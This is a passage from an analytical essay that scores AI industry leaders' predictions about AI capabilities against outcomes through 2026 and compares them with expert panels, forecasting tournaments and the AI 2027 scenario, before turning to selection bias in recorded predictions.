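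It was less clear how much help the intern could have. Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern*, based on the same interview, described a system that would handle small research problems "by itself". In September OpenAI said the intern worked "under human direction". The phrase "by itself" may have come from a journalist, but it gave readers in March reason to expect more independence than OpenAI later required.

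Much of the data OpenAI published on 6 September covered how heavily its researchers used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. Researchers asked for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

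*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 workdays as research output. The figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interpreted the figure more carefully, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

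Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI reported that they generally rose between January and July, but it used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded the uncertain cases. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said on 29 September that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. This suggests that most such tasks still failed or needed a person. But a human intern who finished a third of such tasks without help would be doing well, so the figure is compatible with OpenAI's verdict.

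At the same event, Altman said OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would have an intern within 12 months, although at the time he had called this only a goal. It is easy to count a goal as a prediction only if it is met, so anyone who credits OpenAI with this success should also count the goals it misses.

### Other claims that can be judged

The table covers other prominent claims and includes the intern and 90% claims for comparison. "At most" marks events that had happened by the date in the verdict column, and possibly earlier.

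| Speaker | Said | Claim | Date named | Verdict | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI | Jun 2023 | AI models largely stop making things up | 2025 | Not met | At least 1.4 |
| Amodei | Aug 2023 | In an hour's conversation, AI is hard to tell from a well-educated person | Aug 2026 | True by Feb 2026 | At most 0.8 |
| Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI | Apr 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | Dec 2025 | Not met | At least 1.5 |
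| Altman | Jan 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | 2025 | True at some software companies | About 1 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Jan 2025 | An AI agent codes like a good mid-level engineer | 2025 | Nearer May 2026 | About 1.4 |
| Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Sep 2025 | Late | 2.4 to 3.3 for Anthropic's merged code |
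| Zuckerberg | Apr 2025 | AI writes most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects | Oct 2026 | Probably true | – |
| Altman | Jun 2025 | Systems that can work out "novel insights" | 2026 | True by Sep 2026 | At most 0.8 |
| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Jul 2025 | AI mathematicians that are "world-class" | Jul 2026 | True by Sep 2026 | At most 1.2 |
| Altman | Oct 2025 | An automated research intern | Sep 2026 | True by OpenAI's definition | 0.9 |
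| OpenAI | Nov 2025 | AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | True, and too cautious | At most 0.8 |

Schmidt's forecast may be the most impressive. In July 2025 he thought it likely that there would be AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. By the end of September 2026, according to Patwardhan, OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades. AI then proved several famous conjectures that autumn. A person with that record would be among the best mathematicians alive, so Schmidt's forecast came true at most a couple of months late. He also predicted world-class AI programmers within one or two years, a period that ends in July 2027.

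These mathematical results also confirm Altman's prediction that 2026 would "likely" see systems that can produce novel insights. The word "likely" made this a real forecast, whereas in January 2025 he had said only that agents "may" join the workforce. Agents did change how much code some software companies produced that year. Anthropic's engineers, for example, began merging more code per day in 2025 after four years with no change.

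Whether Zuckerberg was right about 2025 depends on what a mid-level engineer does. If the job is writing code to a clear specification, AI could arguably do it that year. But mid-level engineers also have to work out what to do when nobody has specified the problem. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% in late 2025. Another copy of Claude judged the successes, and the tasks came from Anthropic rather than Meta, so May 2026 is only an approximate date for when AI could do this part of the job. Zuckerberg's later prediction about Meta's code is probably right because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

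Amodei's 2023 prediction came true but mattered less than some people had expected. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, had asked him what AI would be like in three years. In February 2026, Patel told Amodei that his prediction about conversation had been right, but said he felt unsatisfied because he had imagined that a system that talked so well would also automate large parts of office work.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that Musk has simply moved his date. Marcus compares the April 2024 prediction with one from August 2026, in which Musk said that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The newer prediction leaves out physical work, but it is more demanding in one way, because AI would have to beat people at every digital task. If the two are treated as the same prediction, the date slipped by two years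 in about 2.4 years, or 0.83 years per year. At that rate, the stretch factor is 1 / (1 − 0.83), or about 6, and the event would arrive around 2034. Two statements are too few to establish a rate, and AI's progress in 2026 makes 2034 look too late.

All five claims with target dates in 2025 were late, still unfulfilled or only partly true, while all six with dates in 2026 have come true or probably have. Taylor also found that the predictions she evaluated for 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Faster progress could explain some of the difference. Anthropic says the length of tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months but now doubles about every four. People who expected the older pace would have set their 2026 dates too late.

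However, the comparison is biased in favor of the 2026 claims, because a claim dated to the end of 2026 can be counted as true before the year is over but not as false. Some of the boldest claims about 2026 are still pending for this reason.

Whether a claim comes true also seems to depend on its subject. Most of the successes involve mathematics or code, where developers can often check answers automatically and train models on the results. Musk's failed prediction compared AI with human intelligence in general. On the podcast, Amodei said his remaining doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

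### Claims that were too cautious

Some leaders underestimated AI. The day after Amodei's 90% prediction, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI might write "more like 20-30% of the code". AI was already writing more than 25% of Google's new code, according to Fore, so Krishna's forecast left almost no room for growth. The forecast is hard to score because he gave no date, but within a year it was far too low for the leading AI companies.

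OpenAI was too cautious about discoveries. In November 2025 it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. If solving mathematics problems that had been open for decades counts as significant, the 2028 prediction had come true by September 2026, a stretch factor of about 0.3.

In an interview published in September 2026, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but "now I think it may happen." Marcus ridiculed this because Altman had claimed in August 2025 that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. The two statements are compatible, since matching a person with a doctorate falls well short of superintelligence. Altman's earlier view also fits what he wrote in 2024, that superintelligence might be "a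 few thousand days" away, since 3,000 days is over eight years. His change of mind suggests that progress surprised him, but his earlier view can't be called too cautious until superintelligence arrives.

### Claims now falling due

Several of the wordings below come from Taylor's collection.

| Speaker | Said | Claim | Date named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | Dec 2026 |
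| Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | 2025 | AI acts over "infinitely long time horizons" | Dec 2026 |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI does most or all software engineering from start to finish | Jan 2027 at the latest |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Suleyman | Feb 2026 | AI automates most office tasks | Aug 2027 |
| Musk | Aug 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | Dec 2027 |
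| Altman | Oct 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | Mar 2028 |
| Altman | 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), "probably" | Jan 2029 |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | Mar 2024 | AI does well on any test that people can take | Mar 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2025 | AI that can invent theories as original as Einstein's | 2028–2030 |

Musk said his date was "for sure", and it is less than a month away. Suleyman's claim can't literally come true, since nobody can observe an infinitely long task. Huang's prediction looks likely to come true early, because models have gone from very low scores to near-perfect ones on several difficult tests in about two years. Hassabis asked for AI that can come up with something like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and not just prove what people have already conjectured. The mathematical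 proofs of 2026 don't meet that standard.

Few of these leaders give probabilities, but in 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within three years. Amodei told Patel he was 90% sure of getting a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He gave two different timelines for software engineering within about a month. In January 2026 he said AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of the work, but in February he told Patel that end-to-end coding would take one or two years.

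Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" is the most detailed of those due soon. The company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and listed four abilities they would have:

- **Intellect:** matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has reached a comparable level in mathematics, but one discipline isn't most of them. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude still lagged well behind people in judging which goals to pursue.
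- **Computer use:** handling every interface that a person doing digital work can use. In February 2026 Amodei said that models scored 65% to 70% on a standard test of this, up from perhaps 15% about 15 months earlier, and that they weren't yet reliable enough.
- **Long tasks:** working through complex problems for hours, days or even weeks. By Anthropic's account, its best model in March 2026 could manage tasks that take a person 12 hours. If that length doubles every four months, it reaches 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about February 2027.
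- **Physical work:** being able to "interface with the physical world". Anthropic's wording is too vague to score, because a model that sends instructions to laboratory equipment might already qualify.

The prediction looks likely to come true for long tasks but doubtful for Nobel-level ability in most disciplines. In February 2026, Amodei said it was "very clear" that his "country of geniuses" didn't exist yet. Redwood worried in October 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if the prediction didn't come true on time.

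OpenAI's automated researcher isn't due until March 2028, but the company has already changed its description of it. In October 2025 Altman said that the company aimed to build one "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* later described the goal as a group of agents that could independently solve complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026) made a much weaker claim in *Built for broad benefit*, writing that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction of our research" alongside people. In September OpenAI went back to promising "an automated AI researcher".

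OpenAI could arguably declare the June version a success today, because its research organization already has 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which puts agents at about 76% of the combined working time. It couldn't yet claim to have a researcher that chooses its own questions, because people still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI has about 15 months to publish resolution criteria and specify which of the two it means.

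## Have AI company leaders forecast better than outsiders?

On AI capabilities since early 2025, company leaders have forecast better than most outsiders, but probably no better than the outsiders who follow AI most closely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) expected too little progress. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

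Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype, so he has some interest in finding little of it. But he also published his own forecasting errors, and in the worst of them he had underestimated the speed of progress.

His verdict on the leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. The other groups mostly answered fixed questions with numbers, while leaders predict in interviews, essays and podcasts. Someone has to pick which statements count and decide what they meant, usually after the outcome is known, and the result depends heavily on those choices. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs the predictions it considers loudest, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as a hit. Amodei, Musk and Altman made three of the four that missed.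 Adding Schmidt's prediction about AI mathematicians and Altman's about "novel insights" would make the leaders' record look much better.

A tournament avoids this problem because its organizers fix the questions in advance. It also produces Brier scores, which leaders' statements rarely allow.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

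Both groups were far too slow on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
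| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For 2024, the experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

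These forecasters were not hard to beat on AI. The typical tournament participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suit questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

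### The expert panel

The same institute has surveyed a larger group every month since mid-2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the panel's 339 experts, from industry, academia and elsewhere, mostly expected far less from AI than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

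So far, events have moved closer to the leaders' forecasts. Most of the figures below come from a review by Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
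| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming forecast was out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025, expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This may overstate how quickly models improved, because the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had solved three between them and no more than one each. Todd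 puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, perhaps because the problems change over time.

The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath are a more serious miss. Todd expected AI to reach 97% in 2030, and it was at 94% about 13 months after he joined. If 94% is close enough, his stretch factor is about 0.2, meaning progress took about a fifth of the time he predicted. Leaders who predicted progress three times too fast made a smaller error.

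Outsiders' largest error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. These problems are among the most famous in mathematics and carry a $1 million prize each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the result holds, AI solved the problem less than two years after the survey, a stretch factor of about 0.06.

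Newer forecasts of the same event were closer but still look too slow. The expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. As late as June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had taken part, and the question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which adds a delay.

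Most company leaders didn't predict this either. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who did, but Schmidt had left Google's top job long before. OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Leaders' advantage over outsiders in forecasting progress in mathematics was therefore smaller than Todd's ranking suggests.

### Outsiders who got 2025's benchmarks right

Some outsiders forecast very well. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, reviewed the results.

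| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3 model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
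| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right that the FrontierMath score would reach 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd expected only 32%, even though his forecast covered an additional year, and most of the expert panel expected less. The forecasters were no more eminent than the panel. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 80% of those with AI experience had five years or less. But half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also had some help from timing, because the o3 result came out while the survey was open and took the FrontierMath score more than halfway to its final level.

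Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but they were no more accurate. The others did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Even this enthusiastic group expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies started from about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew by a factor of 4.8.

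### The *AI 2027* scenario

One of the most aggressive outside forecasts was *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had worked at OpenAI until 2024, so the forecast wasn't entirely an outsider's.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. These estimates imply stretch factors of roughly 1.5 and 1.3, within the range of 1 to 3 that Todd gives for company leaders. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the 85% they had expected. Revenue grew faster than the scenario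 predicted: it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when according to Todd Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The authors graded themselves, and the grade depends on choices they made. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gives 58% to 66%. Using individual predictions instead would have given higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace according to the curve they originally published, which contained an error, or 1.04 times according to a curve from their model.

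There is also some independent evidence of their skill. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that members of the team came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 when AI Digest scored its 2025 survey.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more critical of *AI 2027*. He compares the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. *AI 2027* projected tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

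Most of that gap is between tests and real work. Estimates based on METR's benchmark, which uses tidy, well-defined tasks, are also far above the companies' figures for the same models: 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Dividing the scenario's ratios by these suggests that its forecast was only about three times as high as the benchmark estimates (111 / 33 ≈ 3.4 and 114 / 41 ≈ 2.8). If task length doubles every four months, that is six or seven months of progress. About 18 months had passed since publication, which implies progress at around 65% of the forecast pace, close to the authors' own estimate. Naam's data are still a good reason not to treat a correct benchmark forecast as a correct forecast about real work.

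### Did leaders know more, or were these years fast?

Leaders see unreleased models and research plans, so they may have forecast better because they knew more. Or they may always predict early dates, as carmakers and fusion companies did, and happen to have spoken just before some years of unusually fast progress. The evidence fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

AI progress sped up in 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. At the historical rate, 12 months of 2025's progress would have taken almost 19 months. Todd's "six to 18 months" would have become about nine to 28 months, and the same reasoning by leaders would have produced forecasts that looked considerably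 less accurate.

Outside experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts roughly right overall, with errors in both directions. If researchers' forecasts were roughly right then and far too slow after 2022, a change in the pace of progress explains this more simply than a permanent lack of imagination. But some outsiders were underestimating AI earlier. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, analyzed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks.

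The climate results from 2022 show that a tendency to expect fast change can be mistaken for knowledge. On the AI questions alone, domain experts seemed to understand their field better than superforecasters did. With the climate questions included, the experts look more like people who expect their own field to move quickly. Company leaders' forecasts since 2025 have been tested only on the equivalent of the AI questions, so the same mistake is possible with them.

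Leaders don't always predict things too early, though. Epoch AI says OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic projected growth of four times or less, both below the existing trend. Anthropic's annualized revenue was at most about $10 billion at the end of 2025, so the $65 billion that Todd gives for September 2026 is at least a sixfold increase. Budgets often cover a whole year's revenue, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI also says that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI seems to have overestimated its revenue at least once. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

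Anthropic's leaders underestimated their own company's sales, which is evidence that AI company leaders don't always predict things too early. But because that forecast was wrong, it doesn't show that they knew more than outsiders. Accurate forecasts of benchmarks didn't require inside information either, since AI Digest's respondents made them from public data. In the expert panel's first three rounds, people from the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and policy specialists. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at five leading AI companies, and few of those 20 would have known as much as a chief executive.

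Outsiders have since moved toward the leaders' views. Both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI by 2040 when the panel answered the question again in April and May 2026 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The leaders may have seen early what others saw later, but it is equally possible that the public evidence had changed.

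A slowdown in AI progress would show better than more fast years whether leaders know more than outsiders or simply lean towards early dates. Leaders who know more should postpone their dates before outsiders notice the slowdown, while those who lean early would keep promising the same things in the same number of months, as Musk did with self-driving. It would also help if leaders answered the expert panel's questions with probabilities. A leader who knows more should sometimes give a lower forecast than the panel and be right, which someone who always leans early could hardly do.

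Forecasts of employment and economic growth are another test, because seeing an unreleased model reveals little about how fast other companies will reorganize around it. Todd reports that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI hadn't had large effects on GDP and jobs by October 2026. The cautious outsiders have been right so far, but the deadlines for the boldest claims haven't passed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. That claim will be hard to score even then, because he said only that AI "could" do this. The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% implied by past trends. If AI keeps passing tests on the leaders' schedule while employment follows the panel's forecast, leaders will have been right about the technology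 and too early about its effects.

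## Which predictions get made, reported and remembered?

The predictions that get made, reported and remembered are mostly those with early dates. Optimistic people are more likely to found companies, and investors and audiences favor those who promise results soon. Journalists then repeat the boldest dates, and people who compile lists of predictions keep the most spectacular failures. The predictions on record would therefore look too early even if every executive gave an honest estimate.

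### Optimists become founders

Suppose two engineers consider the same design for a fusion reactor. One gives it a 10% chance of working and stays in her job, while the other gives it 70% and starts a company. The founder is more optimistic than the average engineer, even though neither engineer exaggerated.

*Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analyzed a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, the owners rated their own chances of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third gave themselves a 10. They gave businesses like their own an average of only 5.9. Earlier studies had found that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

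The survey didn't define success or set a date for it, so the gap between 8.1 and the survival rate isn't an exact measure of error. The gap between 8.1 and 5.9 is better evidence of error, since 68% of owners rated their own chances above those of similar businesses and only 5% rated them below. Nine measures of the owners' preparation, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings.

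The typical owner had already been in business for a year, so these results don't prove that optimists become founders. Cooper and colleagues suggest that owners may have talked themselves into optimism after committing their money. Nearly half of the owners were in retail, which has little in common with fusion or AI.

Later surveys found similar optimism. Fortune (2016) reported that nearly 20% of more than 700 start-up founders were certain their companies would be worth $1 billion, a value very few start-ups reach. *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (Hyytinen, Lahtonen and Pajarinen, 2014) found that new entrepreneurs in the United States and Finland were too optimistic on average, and that their expectations barely helped predict which businesses would survive. A founder's confidence is therefore weak evidence that her company will do better than a less confident founder's.

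Business founders' forecasts can look too low rather than too high if researchers count only the businesses that got going. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (2026) compared expectations with outcomes for 17 million US business applications. Applicants overestimated how many people they would employ in their first year, mainly because many expected to become employers and never did. Those who did become employers usually hired more people than they had expected. It would be a similar mistake to judge self-driving executives by Waymo's recent expansion targets and leave out Argo AI and Cruise.

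### Early dates win money and attention

A founder with a modest forecast may never get the money to start. One entrepreneur interviewed for *The sandwich game* (Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues, 2021) had a plan that showed revenue of 8 million in 2023, and said, "If that number was 3 Million, I can guarantee you I have no money."

Inflated forecasts seem less useful to a company once an investor owns part of it. Collewaert and colleagues also analyzed 320 one-year revenue forecasts that 82 companies gave to a European venture capital firm that already owned part of them, and found no evidence that inflated forecasts helped the companies raise their next round. Founders' forecasts were less inflated than those of hired chief executives.

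The entrepreneur who forecast 8 million had chosen a number high enough to please investors. But a preference for early dates distorts the record even when every estimate is honest. Suppose 20 companies each estimate when fusion will first supply a grid, and the true date is 2040. Their estimates are unbiased, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, so about two-thirds fall within three years of 2040. The company with the earliest date gets the attention.

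Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average size of the largest of *n* such errors, in standard deviations:

$$(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4.$$

For 20 companies this is 1.87. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the earliest date is on average 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 years too early, which puts it in 2034. If the companies made their estimates in 2030, a ten-year wait would look like a wait of 4.4 years, a stretch factor of about 2.3. This happens even though nobody lied and the 20 estimates are right on average.

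The earliest predicted date gets even earlier as more companies make predictions. The fusion industry's survey covered 23 companies in 2021 and 56 in 2026. Under the same assumptions, that growth would make the earliest date about a year earlier, even if the technology's prospects hadn't changed.

The calculation assumes that the companies' errors are independent. In practice they share suppliers, scientific papers and physics problems, so they tend to be wrong together. If the errors of any two companies have a correlation of *r*, the earliest date is on average too early by

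$$1.87 \times 3 \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

years. That is 4.0 years for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.8 years for a correlation of 0.9. But the more the errors overlap, the less the average of all 20 estimates can be trusted. At 0.9, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 2.8 years, and comparing the companies with one another won't reveal it.

Singling out the earliest predicted date can't explain the whole record. It has no effect on an average, yet the average date in McKinsey's surveys of the car industry kept moving later. Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving have repeatedly been too early, which also suggests something other than bad luck. If an executive named the earliest date only because of an unlucky error, their subsequent predictions should be too late about as often as too early.

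### The press repeats the boldest dates

A journalist who called all 20 fusion companies could report the median date, but an early date makes a better story. Quoting more companies doesn't help much if the journalist picks the earliest dates, since the three earliest out of 20 are on average 4.4 years too early. The three companies agree because the journalist chose them for their early dates, but readers might think they confirm one another.

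Press coverage of this kind may be why people remember the car executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 or 2021 better than they remember the more cautious majority, such as Travis Kalanick, who gave reporters no date.

### Archives keep the failures

Pestov, who compiled a list of technology insiders' worst predictions, writes that the best-remembered predictions are those that show "spectacular misjudgment". Using such a list to estimate how often predictions come true will give a badly distorted answer.

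The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* describes Patrick Grady's archive of the same name, which appears online as Boys Who Cried AI. Grady collects forecasts that have failed or are still open. Of the 34 on the list, 20 are closed, and all 20 are marked incorrect. Because the list leaves out predictions that came true, its success rate would be zero whatever the forecasters' real record was.

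Some of the 20 verdicts are also questionable. Four of the quotations contain no date. Andrew Ng, for example, said that AI could probably automate any mental task taking under a second "either now or in the near future". The archive scores this as a prediction for 2021. It also counts a 2016 remark by Mark Zuckerberg as a failed prediction, although he was describing "one of our goals".

Another entry without a deadline is Sam Altman's 2023 statement that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". The archive closed it after Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He thought he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

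Of the five forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger that were settled by 4 September 2026, one came true. It was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The five aren't a random sample, because the site looks for the loudest predictions. Even if they were, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72% (a 95% confidence interval). The site rated three of its six open forecasts as on track, and if those three came true before any others were settled, the share of settled forecasts that came true would rise from 20% to 50%.

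Both collections count a 2016 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, as a failure. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger judges the remark by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth suggests his advice about training was bad, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

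The totals also depend on whether one counts people or statements. One version of Keenable's list of missed deadlines counts every statement, and includes 44 statements by 30 people. Musk is one of the 30 people (3%) but made six of the statements (14%).

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months in each edition and grades every one in the following edition.

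| Collection | What it includes | Settled | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys Who Cried AI | Failures and open cases | 20 | 0 |
| Keenable | Missed deadlines | 44 | 0 |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" predictions | 5 | 1 |
| State of AI Report | All of its own predictions | 69 | 33, and 13 in part |

The State of AI Report's predictions were fully right 48% of the time. Someone who saved only its failures would have 23 confident, false statements. The 48% isn't a base rate for executives, because the report's authors choose the questions and grade themselves. Their choice of subject affects the score a lot. When they analyzed their forecasts up to the 2024 edition, counting partial successes as half, they scored 75% on the AI industry but only 38% on investment.

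People use past failures to judge current forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy, came across the argument that forecasters should correct for repeated hype about AI. A list of failed predictions can show that hype occurred, but not how large the correction should be.

### What a fair sample needs

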